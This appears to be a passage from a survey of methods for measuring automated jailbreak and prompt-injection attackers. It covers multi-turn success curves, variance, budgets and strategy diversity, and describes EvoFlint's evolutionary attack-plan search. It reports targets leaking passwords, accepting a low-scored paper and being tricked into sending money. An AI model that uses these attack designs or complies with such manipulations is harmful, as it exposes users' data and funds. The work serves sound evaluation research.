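When the attacker learns from its failures, the curve has to be measured. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets in 21 scenarios. Most are prompt injections or attempts to obtain protected data. In one, the target summarises reviews of a scientific paper and the attacker tries to get the paper accepted despite its low scores. Each of the nine attacker-target pairings had five attempts per scenario, for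 a total of 945 attempts of up to 15 rounds each.

The attacker keeps its history across rounds, but the target starts each round in a new session, so the rounds are closer to PAIR's revisions than to the turns of a conversation. An attack counts as successful if the target's output meets a fixed criterion, such as containing a secret password.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that had succeeded by each round. The last column is calculated from the counts. It gives the average chance, per round since the row above, that an attempt that had not yet succeeded would succeed.

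| Round | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All targets | Chance per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 0.5 |

A test that ended after the first message would have found almost no successes. More than half came after the fifth round, and the curve was still rising at the round limit. The ranking of Opus and GPT-5.4 reversed between rounds 10 and 15, but they finished only five successes apart out of 315 attempts each, a difference that could easily be chance.

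Differences between scenarios were more stable. In a follow-up with 60 attempts per target, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30 of them, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted the bad paper in 26, compared with 1 for GPT-5.4 and none for Opus. A different mix of scenarios could therefore have changed the order of the combined curves.

A control experiment showed that repetition alone does not explain the rise. On three scenarios with up to 15 tries, attackers that could see their earlier tries and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 attempts, while attackers without that history never succeeded.

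With the same attacker instructions, giving the target a memory of earlier rounds lowered the attack success rate from 57% to 31%. The rate was 15% when the attacker's instructions also took the target's memory into account. A curve measured over fresh sessions can therefore greatly overstate success in one continuous conversation, at least for this kind of attack.

### Reading a curve over turns

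The last column of the table is an estimate of the hazard, the chance that an attempt succeeds at a particular turn if it hasn't succeeded before. Writing h(t) for the hazard at turn t, the share of attempts that succeed by turn T is

F(T) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T)).

A gradual attacker such as Crescendo should have a low hazard at first and a higher one once it has laid the groundwork. We would expect a constant hazard if each turn were an independent try at equally difficult goals. A falling hazard is harder to interpret because the easy goals drop out first. Assistant B's hazard falls from 10% on the first attempt to zero afterwards, although the assistant hasn't changed. To find out whether later turns help, a tester has to follow the hazard within groups of similar goals.

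An attempt that reaches the 15-turn limit without succeeding shows only that success would have taken more turns, if it was possible at all. Attempts that end early for other reasons, such as a technical fault, leave the same uncertainty and should be excluded from the hazard's denominator for later turns.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, 13 attempts stopped early on a result that the final criterion doesn't count as a success. The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives final rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, while the full version gives 7.9% to 16.8%. These percentages correspond to 121 and 108 successes respectively, a difference of 13. However those attempts would have ended, the overall rate lies between 11.4% and 12.8%.

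A tester can obtain the whole curve from one set of long runs by counting the attempts that had succeeded by each turn, as Jain and colleagues did. This works if the attacker would have behaved the same way under a shorter limit. An attacker that plans its conversation for ten turns may ask for nothing harmful before the eighth, so its success rate at turn five is a poor estimate of how often an attack designed for five turns would succeed.

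The turn at which an attack succeeds can also exaggerate how many turns it needed. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed the early messages from attack conversations and sent the rest to the target in a new conversation, where it generated new replies. On average, about half the original messages were enough to get equally far. The attacker may still have needed the discarded half to discover the useful messages. Some attacks need no build-up. In Owiredu-Ashley's test of ADVERSA-Red, both successes against Claude Opus 4.6 came in the first round.

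### Counting calls, computation and money

Two attacks with equal success rates can require very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies immediately and another that complies on the tenth try. If ten tries are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% against both. The paper proposes plotting success against computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 trillion FLOPs for 1,000 tokens. The total includes computation by the attacker, the target and the judge.

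Attacks can rank differently by final success rate than by the compute they need. Against one version of Tulu 3, an open 8B model, PAIR succeeded on 75% of HarmBench goals within ten steps, while an attack that picks from ready-made templates succeeded on 67%. But PAIR needed about 80 trillion operations per goal to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 41 trillion for the template attack.

Counting FLOPs makes very different attacks comparable, but the total includes the compute used to run the target. A larger target therefore looks harder to break even if the attack succeeds after the same number of tries. The count also leaves out work done before the test. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would register as using no compute. The compute used to train attackers such as SEMA and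 GPT-Red is also missing unless a study reports it separately.

Commercial developers usually don't publish enough information to calculate their models' FLOPs. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, therefore count calls to the target, which anyone can observe and which providers limit through quotas and account suspensions. Every reply counts, including refusals, warm-up replies and each reply in a batch. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led random text changes by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. (The extra calls also give the judge more chances to err.)

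He and colleagues count calls to the attacker model separately from calls to the target, because a method can reduce one by increasing the other. In a second test with at most 20 target calls per goal, TAP averaged about 50 attacker calls, while the random changes needed none. The protocol doesn't yet cover multi-turn attacks, in which some calls take more compute than others. If every turn adds L tokens and the target rereads the whole conversation each time, it must process about L · T(T + 1)/2 tokens over T turns. Going from five turns to ten then raises the total from 15L to 55L, almost four times as much, unless the provider can reuse earlier computation.

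The 945 attempts in *Adaptive Adversaries* took 13,189 rounds (about 26,000 model calls) and an estimated 110 million tokens, or roughly 244 calls and a million tokens per success. Jain and colleagues didn't log the charges, so the dollar cost per success is unknown. To plot success against dollars spent, researchers have to record token counts and prices during the run, since prices change quickly.

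The number of attempts also matters for claims about combining attackers. Jain and colleagues report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but the three together also had three times as many attempts. With that many attempts, the best attacker might have found as many distinct inputs or more. For each target, the combined count equals the sum of the three separate counts, so no two attackers wrote the same successful input, which is unsurprising with free-form messages.

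### What a full curve has to show

For multi-turn attackers, the most useful horizontal axis is the number of interactions with the target, including retries that the code later deletes. Marks along the curve can show where turns end and new attempts begin. Token counts for the attacker, target and judge should accompany the number of interactions, because runs with the same number can use different amounts of compute. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials and whether one harmful reply is enough for success. It also recommends stating whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the target's safety system, which an outsider wouldn't have.

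At each point, the study should give the number of attempts still running as well as the share that has succeeded, with a margin for chance. It also helps to publish the number of successes for every goal, since these counts distinguish an assistant like A from one like B. They allow others to calculate ASR@k for any k up to the number of attempts made. If a goal had n attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

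1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For two successes in ten attempts, ASR@3 comes to 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This works only if the tester makes all n attempts on every goal instead of moving on after the first success.

The same graph should also show a single-turn baseline. If the attacker gets ten attempts of five turns each, the baseline sends the plain request in 50 separate conversations, with the same target settings and judge. If the multi-turn curve counts a success in any reply, the baseline should as well. The gap between the curves at each number of interactions measures how much the attacker adds beyond repeating the request. A second baseline, such as PAIR with the same attacker model, would help isolate the benefit of holding a conversation.

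Most published results can't be turned into such curves afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their comparison because the available logs didn't contain enough detail. If a study saves every reply, its verdict and the settings that produced it, later researchers can calculate the success rate at any budget up to the largest one the study ran.

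## How much results vary from run to run

Running the same attacker against the same target twice will usually give two different success rates. A difference between two targets or two attackers means little until we know how large a difference chance alone can produce, and repeating a run reveals only some of the variation.

| Source of variation | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
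| Sampling in the attacker and target | The wording of messages and replies, and so the course of the conversation | Repeat complete runs with the same settings |
| Sampling in the judge | The verdict on the same reply | Score the same replies several times |
| Choice of goals | Which requests are on the list | Calculate an interval or use a second list |
| Training of the attacker | The habits that a trained attacker learns | Train it several times |
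| Silent changes to hosted models | The model or the filters around it | Repeat a small fixed test before and after each run |
| Interface errors | Replies that arrive cut off or not at all | Count errors separately from failed attacks |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the judge by rerunning it on the same replies and on versions changed in ways that don't affect harmfulness, such as new formatting. If a study doesn't report how much its complete runs vary, they treat the differences in its results as descriptions of what happened once.

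### Why conversations diverge

A language model normally writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list of probabilities. Suppose a run involves L draws, and two runs that have matched so far make the same next draw with probability at most c. The probability that they match throughout is then at most cᴸ. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) apply this bound to security-testing agents. If c is 0.99, two runs match at most 37% of the time over 100 draws and at most about 0.004% over 1,000. A single reply can contain several hundred tokens, so two five-turn conversations will almost certainly differ. Once they do, the attacker reads a different reply and writes a different next message.

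Lowering the temperature raises c, but Noumi and colleagues argue that reducing L helps more, for example by letting ordinary code make routine decisions. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that results won't be fully deterministic even at a temperature of zero. A fixed seed makes the random draws repeat, but a hosted model's output may still differ because the provider may change the model or the hardware, and even a tiny change in the computed probabilities can change a token.

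Different conversations can still have the same outcome. In the 400-run study, GPT-4o-mini broke into all three services on the test computer in 56 of 100 runs, and each of those 56 runs went through a different sequence of stages. Differences between runs affect the success rate only if they change the verdict, and testers have to repeat runs to find out how often that happens.

### The margin around a single rate

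The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of which true rates are compatible with an observed one. If an attacker reaches a share p of n goals, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes on 15 goals give an observed rate of 20% and an interval from about 7% to 45%. Larger lists do better, but not as much as one might expect. Zhang and colleagues measured 74.2% for Crescendo against GPT-4o with up to 50 interactions, or 118 of 159 goals. The interval runs from 67% to 80%, about 7 points either way.

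This interval treats the goals as a random sample from a larger set of similar goals, so it accounts for chance in both the choice of goals and the conversations. In the library example from the discussion of repeated attempts, assistant A has a 10% chance of revealing the ending of each of 100 novels, while assistant B always reveals the same ten endings. If a tester repeats the test on the same novels, A's rate varies with a standard deviation of 3 points and B's doesn't vary at all. With a new random list of 100 novels each time, both rates would vary by about 3 points, so B's identical results on one list don't mean that its rate will hold on another.

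### Measured spreads

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker model could trick AI agents into sending money or giving away private information, and ran part of the experiment three times with identical settings. In the social-media tasks, the agent could check the attacker's story with the user's contacts. In the spending tasks, the agent managed its own allowance and accomplices confirmed the attacker's story. The table gives the mean success rate and the standard deviation across the three runs, in percentage points.

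| Target | Social-media tasks | Spending tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.3 (SD 5.8) | 33.3 (SD 0.0) |
| GLM-5 | 13.3 (SD 5.8) | 11.1 (SD 9.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 (SD 11.5) | 38.9 (SD 9.6) |

The average standard deviation is 7.1 points. These values are consistent with groups of about ten social-media tasks and six spending tasks, where a single task can move a rate by 10 or 17 points respectively. With ten independent tasks and a 53% success rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 16 points, so the measured 11.5 is unsurprising. Three runs with two successes each would produce GPT-5.4's standard deviation of 0.0, so that result doesn't mean the model is unusually stable. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

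He, Han and colleagues argue that their full set of tasks keeps the overall rates stable. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 11.5 points on ten tasks would fall to about 3 points on the 160 tasks in each language. But a change to the hosted model could shift many tasks at once, and adding more tasks wouldn't average that out.

AMT-X's strict success rate ranged from 66.7% to 78.6% across its three full runs. Shen and colleagues disclose that their detailed breakdowns by target, harm category and technique come from the highest run. With this much spread, the best of three runs will on average be about 5 points above the true rate. Patterns in the highest run may also be partly luck, and Shen and colleagues didn't check whether they recur in the other two.

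*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents, reports more stable results. Its overall success rate barely changed when 60 cases were each run three times, and 27 of its 30 categories varied by at most one success. The overall rate is the better evidence of stability, because the categories averaged only two cases each, which left little room for larger changes.

Retraining an attacker can change its success rate far more than rerunning it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs. Over 36,864 training attacks per run, the attackers succeeded 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% of the time. If we treat the attacks as independent, each rate has a margin of error of only half a percentage point. The average across runs is 25%, but with only three runs, the interval around it is roughly 5% to 45%.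 Each attacker also faced its own defender, so the spread partly reflects differences between the defenders.

### Several attempts at the same goals

Attempts at the same goal tend to have the same outcome. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) provides evidence from a neighbouring field, testing whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. Two identical runs on 100 cases had success rates of 56% and 52%. Eleven cases succeeded only in the first run and seven only in the second, so 18 outcomes changed although the totals differed by only four. The other 82 cases had the same outcome both times. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.64 between two attempts at the same case.

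This correlation reduces the value of repeated attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction called the design effect. For k attempts per goal with correlation ρ, it is

1 + (k − 1) · ρ.

Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent attempts they are equivalent to. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 159 goals and ρ is 0.64, as in the kernel study. The design effect is 6.76, so the 1,590 attempts are equivalent to about 235 independent ones. If 74% of them succeed, the margin of error is 5.6 percentage points either way. Treating all 1,590 attempts as independent would understate it as 2.2 points.

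Even unlimited attempts at those 159 goals would leave a margin of 5.4 points, whereas a single attempt at each of 318 goals would reduce it to 4.8. Adding goals is therefore the better way to estimate a general success rate more precisely. Repeated attempts are useful for measuring how the target handles each goal.

Kaur treats the design effect as an approximation and prefers a two-level model, in which each goal has its own chance of success and each attempt at that goal succeeds or fails with that chance. A simpler alternative is to draw goals at random from the results many times, keeping all attempts at each goal together, and measure how much the success rate varies. For ASR@k, the tester computes one value per goal and then treats the goals as the sample.

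A study also has to state whether it counts goals or replies. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a reply that a judge considered more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives an interval from 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic drew five replies per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't work out the share of harmful replies, which is closer to what users would experience.

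### Comparing results goal by goal

When two targets face the same goals, a paired comparison uses only the goals on which their results differ. This removes much of the noise by excluding goals that are easy or impossible on both targets. Treating the two runs of *Patch-to-PoC* as separate samples gives a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of almost 14. Pairing the cases reduces the margin to about 8. The difference is still compatible with zero, as it should be for two runs of the same setup.

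The number of verdicts that change between runs also helps to judge small differences between attackers. For example, Crescendo succeeded on eight more goals against GPT-4o when Zhang and colleagues cut its budget. If 28 of the 159 verdicts changed between runs, about the same share as in the kernel study, chance would produce a gap of eight or more goals nearly one time in five. This check requires the verdict for each goal, so it can't be done for studies that publish only totals.

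### What zero successes can rule out

If an attacker fails on all n goals, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Zero successes on 15 goals are compatible with a success rate of up to 18%, and zero on 520 with a rate of up to 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 goals with no successes, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur calculates that a target with a true failure rate of 0.1% would show no failures on a 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

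The bound applies only to the attacker tested. GOAT succeeded on none of 159 goals against GPT-6 Astra, which puts its success rate below 1.9% on goals of this kind, but SEMA-Auto achieved more than a third of the same goals. The bound also requires independent trials. If the outcome depends mostly on the goal, ten failed attempts at each of 100 goals may provide little more information than 100 independent trials, and the bound would then be about 3% instead of 0.3%.

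Kaur counts the whole campaign of an attacker that adapts to replies as one trial. For example, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each written in response to the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition has to start from the beginning and share nothing with the earlier one. PLAGUE doesn't meet this condition unless the tester resets its memory between goals.

A few failed campaigns can still be strong evidence that a target is acceptable if the attacker fails much more often against acceptable targets than against unsafe ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign succeeds against an unsafe target 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable target as with an unsafe one. If the campaign instead succeeds against acceptable targets 85% of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely.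 To estimate the success rate against unsafe targets, testers need to run the attacker on a target they already know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers rarely report such a test.

### Server errors that looked like refusals

These intervals don't account for mistakes in recording the results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* ran each of four attacker models 100 times against a deliberately vulnerable computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B in 25. Earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times. In five runs, a model with GPT-4o-mini's 56% success rate would have about a 12% chance of succeeding at most once and about a 6% chance of succeeding every time.

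An earlier draft reported that Claude had refused in 42% of its runs. A check of the full logs found no refusals. Anthropic's overloaded servers had rejected 91 of 1,135 calls, and the code recorded each rejection as a refusal. The rejections arrived in about half a second, much faster than Claude's real replies. In one run, Claude had carried out four steps under the same instructions before the first error.

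These errors cut short all 39 of Claude's unsuccessful runs, and the other 61 succeeded. The 61% success rate therefore reflects the state of Anthropic's servers that night as much as Claude's skill. The errors also came in clusters. Claude's success rate on one of the three services, a website, fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, while the other models showed no such trend. Someone comparing Claude's early and late runs could have mistaken an overloaded server for a change in the model.

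When the errors affect the target, recording them as failed attacks makes the target look safer. Noumi and colleagues suspect these errors are most common when an attack is working, because providers are more likely to block or cut off harmful replies. They recommend a separate category for attempts that a judge can't score. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, 55 fail and 15 can't be scored, the success rate is between 30% and 45%.

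Silent changes to a hosted model are harder to spot because they leave no error message. Midway through a project by Noumi and colleagues, the model that wrote their attack prompts began refusing work it had done the week before. The provider had changed its safety filter, though their own code was the same. They recommend using dated model versions and running a small fixed test at the start of each campaign. The test is needed even with a dated version because the provider may change the filters around the model.

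### From repeating a run to reproducing a conclusion

Repeating a run with the same code, models, goals and settings measures how much chance affects the result. Rerunning released code, often later and with a slightly different setup, tests whether other people can obtain the published figure. Reproducing a conclusion means testing the claim on new targets or with a different attacker, so the exact figure may change even if the claim is right.

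Rebuilding an attacker from its paper can introduce errors larger than chance variation. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published attacks into working code. On the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, its versions initially scored an average of 16.2 points below the published success rates. A second round of corrections cut the gap to 7.6 points. Small mistakes in the prompts, the order of steps or the retry rules had made the attacks look weaker than they were.

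TEMPEST is a multi-turn attacker that explores several conversations in parallel and drops the unpromising ones. Its developers reported success rates of 97% to 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) used their released code but replaced the GPT-4 attacker model with DeepSeek V3.1, allowed six parallel conversations instead of five, and tested ten different targets. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against six of the targets and 42% to 78% of the time against the other four.

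This supports the claim that TEMPEST works well against many newer models. It doesn't test whether the original figures are repeatable, because Young tested none of the original targets and reports only one run per target. Some differences between the new targets are still too large to be chance. TEMPEST succeeded on 97% of the 100 goals against the standard version of Kimi K2, and on 42% of the same goals against the version that reasons before answering. The gap between OpenAI's two open models, 78% for the smaller and 73% for the larger, is well within the margin of error.

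The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and scored the replies, and its verdicts differed from those of a second judge, Llama Guard 3, in 21% of a sample of 500 conversations. DeepSeek alone flagged 74 of these conversations as harmful and Llama Guard alone flagged 32, so switching to Llama Guard would have lowered the share judged harmful by about 8 percentage points. Young published the verdict for every goal and target, so other researchers can make paired comparisons without running the attacks again.

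## Which strategies an attacker tries and which it misses

Repeating a run reduces uncertainty due to chance, but it can't show how a target would respond to an approach the attacker never uses. Suppose an attacker gets endings out of the library assistant only by posing as a theatre director staging the novel. The developer trains the assistant to be wary of theatre directors, and the attacker's success rate falls from 40% to 2%. A request for a French summary of the last chapter may still work as well as before.

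Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, express the problem as an inequality. Sort all strategies into classes, and let R(c) be the share of cases in which the target holds out against the best attacker that uses only class c. A test that covers a limited set S of classes then measures

min R(c) over the classes in S ≥ min R(c) over all classes.

Suppose an assistant protects 98% of endings against requests for stage adaptations, 95% against false claims of authority and 60% against translation requests. If robustness is defined as the lowest of these rates, a test without translation requests would put it at 95% instead of 60%. The measured and actual values match only if the test includes the class of strategy the assistant resists least.

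They cite an example from their own field, prompt injection. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique, text that imitates the start of a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also use this technique but evidently didn't explore it far enough.

A defence can also lower the success rate without blocking any method of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of three defences against prompt injection. PI-Guard lowered the success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked. Training on narrow attacks can even make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. In another study they cite, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after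 a model's safety training included attacks clustered around two templates. In a jailbreak example, training on ActorBreaker's conversations protected a model against ActorBreaker but hardly against X-Teaming.

### Coverage, similarity and the effective number

The simplest measure of variety is coverage, the share of a fixed list of strategies that the attacker uses at least once. The attacker AutoPI works through a list of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It can write an attack for each sub-technique and then rework the failures. Damianakis and Psounis, who built AutoPI, count a technique as covered only if an attack that uses it succeeds. By this count, AutoPI covered more than 90% of the techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, while no other attacker they ran exceeded 65%.

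Counting only successes suits a search for vulnerabilities but doesn't help to interpret a low success rate. Against a very robust target, coverage would be close to zero whether the attacker had tried all 34 techniques or just one. A tester who wants to claim robustness also needs to know what share of the techniques the attacker tried. The stopping rule also affects coverage, because an attacker that moves on after its first success doesn't test the remaining techniques. AutoPI normally stops this way, so its coverage depends partly on the order in which it tries the techniques.

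Coverage ignores how often the attacker uses each strategy. The effective number of strategies takes this into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of attacks that use each strategy, the effective number is the exponential of their entropy:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The exponential of the entropy equals the number of strategies that would produce the same entropy if the attacker used them equally often. Suppose an attacker uses four strategies in 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its conversations. The common strategy contributes 0.25 to the entropy and the three rare ones contribute 0.69, for a total of 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.6. The attacker covers 100% of a four-item list, but its variety is equivalent to using 2.6 strategies equally often. Uneven use also affects measured success rates. In ten independent attempts at a goal, this attacker has a 35% chance of never using a particular rare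 strategy. If the target is vulnerable only to that strategy, the evaluation will count more than a third of such goals as defended.

Unlike both of these measures, similarity between prompts doesn't require a list of strategies. A model converts each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings indicates how alike the texts are. A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Averaging the cosine over all pairs of prompts gives a single figure for the attacker.

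This figure depends heavily on the subject of the prompts. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write prompts that each paired one of 50 harmful goals with a known strategy. In one of their four comparisons, the average similarity was 0.72 for two prompts with the same goal and strategy, 0.65 when only the strategy differed and 0.35 when only the goal differed. Across all four, changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, and changing the goal lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

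Song and colleagues remove the part of each prompt's embedding that identifies the goal before they compare prompts. This correction can change how attackers rank. On AdvBench, TROJail, a trained multi-turn attacker, ranked sixth of ten for variety within a goal before the correction and first after it.

### Fifteen runs of a fixed strategy

An attacker may not need a list of written strategies to vary its conversations, since a language model that samples its words at random will write a different one each time. This would explain why, over 15 runs in MT-JailBench, Crescendo's message writer did about as well with one fixed strategy and a high temperature of 1.2 as X-Teaming's did with a new written strategy each time.

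Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar messages for the same goal were across runs. The table gives the average cosine similarity for the first turn and for all turns together.

| Message writer | Target | First turn | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Llama 3 70B | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| X-Teaming | Llama 3 70B | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| Crescendo | GPT-4o | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.809 |

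X-Teaming's conversations were somewhat more varied in the first turn, but the difference almost disappeared when averaged over all turns. That average includes the first turn, so the later turns must have been more alike than the average. If every conversation with GPT-4o lasted five turns, the later turns had an average similarity of about 0.82 for both attackers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conversations may converge on the harmful goal, and conclude that an attacker doesn't always need an explicit pool of strategies.

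This is well supported as a finding about success rates, but it is weaker evidence that the two attackers explored the same range of strategies. All the compared messages share a goal, which by itself makes them similar, and the measurement didn't remove the goal from the embeddings. As a conversation approaches its goal, every strategy has to mention the same things. For example, an attacker posing as a theatre director and one posing as a French teacher will both end up asking about the last chapter, even though the target may have trusted them for different reasons.

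Similar wording doesn't imply a similar strategy. "As the author's editor, I need a summary of the last chapter" and "For my French class, I need a summary of the last chapter" share most of their words, but the first appeals to authority and the second presents the request as a learning exercise. "Our play needs its final scene, so whom does the detective accuse?" and "Which name should the inspector read out at the end of our radio drama?" share very few words, but both present the question as help with writing a script.

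The design also limits what the 15 runs can show about coverage, because Zhang and colleagues dropped each goal from later runs once an attack had succeeded. The experiment therefore counts the goals each attacker reached but not the different ways it could reach them. If Crescendo succeeded on 100 goals in one way and X-Teaming succeeded on the same 100 in five ways, their curves would look identical. A developer who then trained the target to resist Crescendo's approach would see a large difference between the two attackers.

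### EvoFlint and its archive of failures

In September 2026, Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *EvoFlint*, introduced an attacker that is meant to collect different ways of breaking a target. It uses quality-diversity search, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that keeps solutions that are both good and unlike one another. Earlier work had applied this approach to single prompts. EvoFlint evolves conversation plans, each consisting of several phases with an objective and a limited number of turns. A plan for the library assistant might spend two turns discussing stagecraft, three on the novel's characters and two on the final scene. One generation of the search goes as follows:

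1. The code selects existing plans from the archive.
2. A language model produces new ones. In 35% of cases it revises a plan after reading the transcript of its conversation, and in another 35% it changes a plan freely. It combines phases from two plans in 20% of cases and invents a plan from scratch in 10%.
3. An attacker model adapts each new plan to a concrete goal and carries it out in three trials of up to ten turns. A trial ends early after three refusals in a row.
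4. A judge scores every reply. The plan receives two scores, the share of trials that succeeded and the highest severity of any reply.
5. The code decides which plans enter the archive.
6. Another model reads the generation's conversations and writes up to three lessons about the target, which guide the next generation.

The severity score lets the search learn from failed plans. A plan that gets the assistant to narrow the suspects to two before refusing scores higher than one the assistant refuses at every turn, even though neither obtains the name.

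The archive has a section of up to 15 plans for each of six risk categories. A plan's novelty is the average distance between the embedding of its description and those of its nearest neighbours in the section. The code also ranks the plan's scores against those neighbours. A new plan enters if no existing member beats it on both novelty and rank. This allows a fairly successful plan to survive if it is unlike the others, and probably keeps out repeated copies of a very successful one.

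Qiao and colleagues ran five generations against each target, with 15 new plans per category per generation. All the attackers in the table used the same model, a version of Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed. The figures are the percentage of the 159 HarmBench goals that each attacker achieved.

| Attacker | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 53.5 | 41.5 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
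| X-Teaming | 62.3 | 76.1 | 17.4 | 20.2 |
| EvoFlint | 98.7 | 94.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 |

EvoFlint's lead is large, but the attackers' budgets weren't equal. EvoFlint's search alone allowed 450 new plans and 1,350 trial conversations per target and adapted to each target, while the other attackers ran with their default settings. X-Teaming also completed only 94 of the 159 goals against Claude, and the Crescendo run labelled Qwen3-32B actually used a related model, Qwen3.5-27B.

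The results by category are more informative than the totals because they show developers where further safety training would help most. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint achieved 91% of the cybercrime goals, 9% of those involving other illegal activities and none of the chemical and biological ones. Against GPT-5.4, the figures were 88%, 36% and 47%. The zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is based on 75 new plans and their predecessors, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that more generations or different starting plans might change it.

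These categories describe what the attacker asked for, not how it asked. There is less evidence about the variety of its approaches. After five generations against GPT-4o, the archive held 39 plans with names and descriptions, including one in which the attacker speaks as a historian of the future and another in which it poses as a debate coach. Qiao and colleagues set out to examine whether the conversations were diverse in wording and structure, but they report examples and counts instead of a diversity score. The code compares plans only within a category, so the same approach could appear in all six categories and be counted six times. The archive also compares plans by their descriptions, but the attacker model improvises the messages, so two plans with very different descriptions may lead to much the same conversation.

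### Narrowing during training

Reinforcement learning that rewards only success gives an attacker no incentive to keep using strategies that work less often than its most successful one. The resulting loss of variety is called mode collapse. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measured it in three training runs, in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker learned to write single-message attacks. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals before training and again afterward. The table shows the average distance between attacks on the same goal after training, as a share of the distance before training.

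| Run | Distance remaining | Distance remaining, similar lengths | Success on first attempt, before and after | Share of most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 71% | 4% → 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% | 0% → 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 63% | 72% | 0% → 77% | 32% |

As the attackers became far more successful, the spread of their attacks in embedding space fell by nearly 40%. Part of this drop occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the drop was about 30%. The decline was also uneven. In the second run, the spread was 66% above its starting value after two updates, so a check at that point would have suggested that training was making the attacks more varied.

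Runs 1 and 3 lost the same share of their spread but ended with very different mixes of strategies, a difference that can't be seen from the distances alone. Converting the reported entropies gives an effective number of about two strategies for the last four updates of run 1, and about four for run 3.

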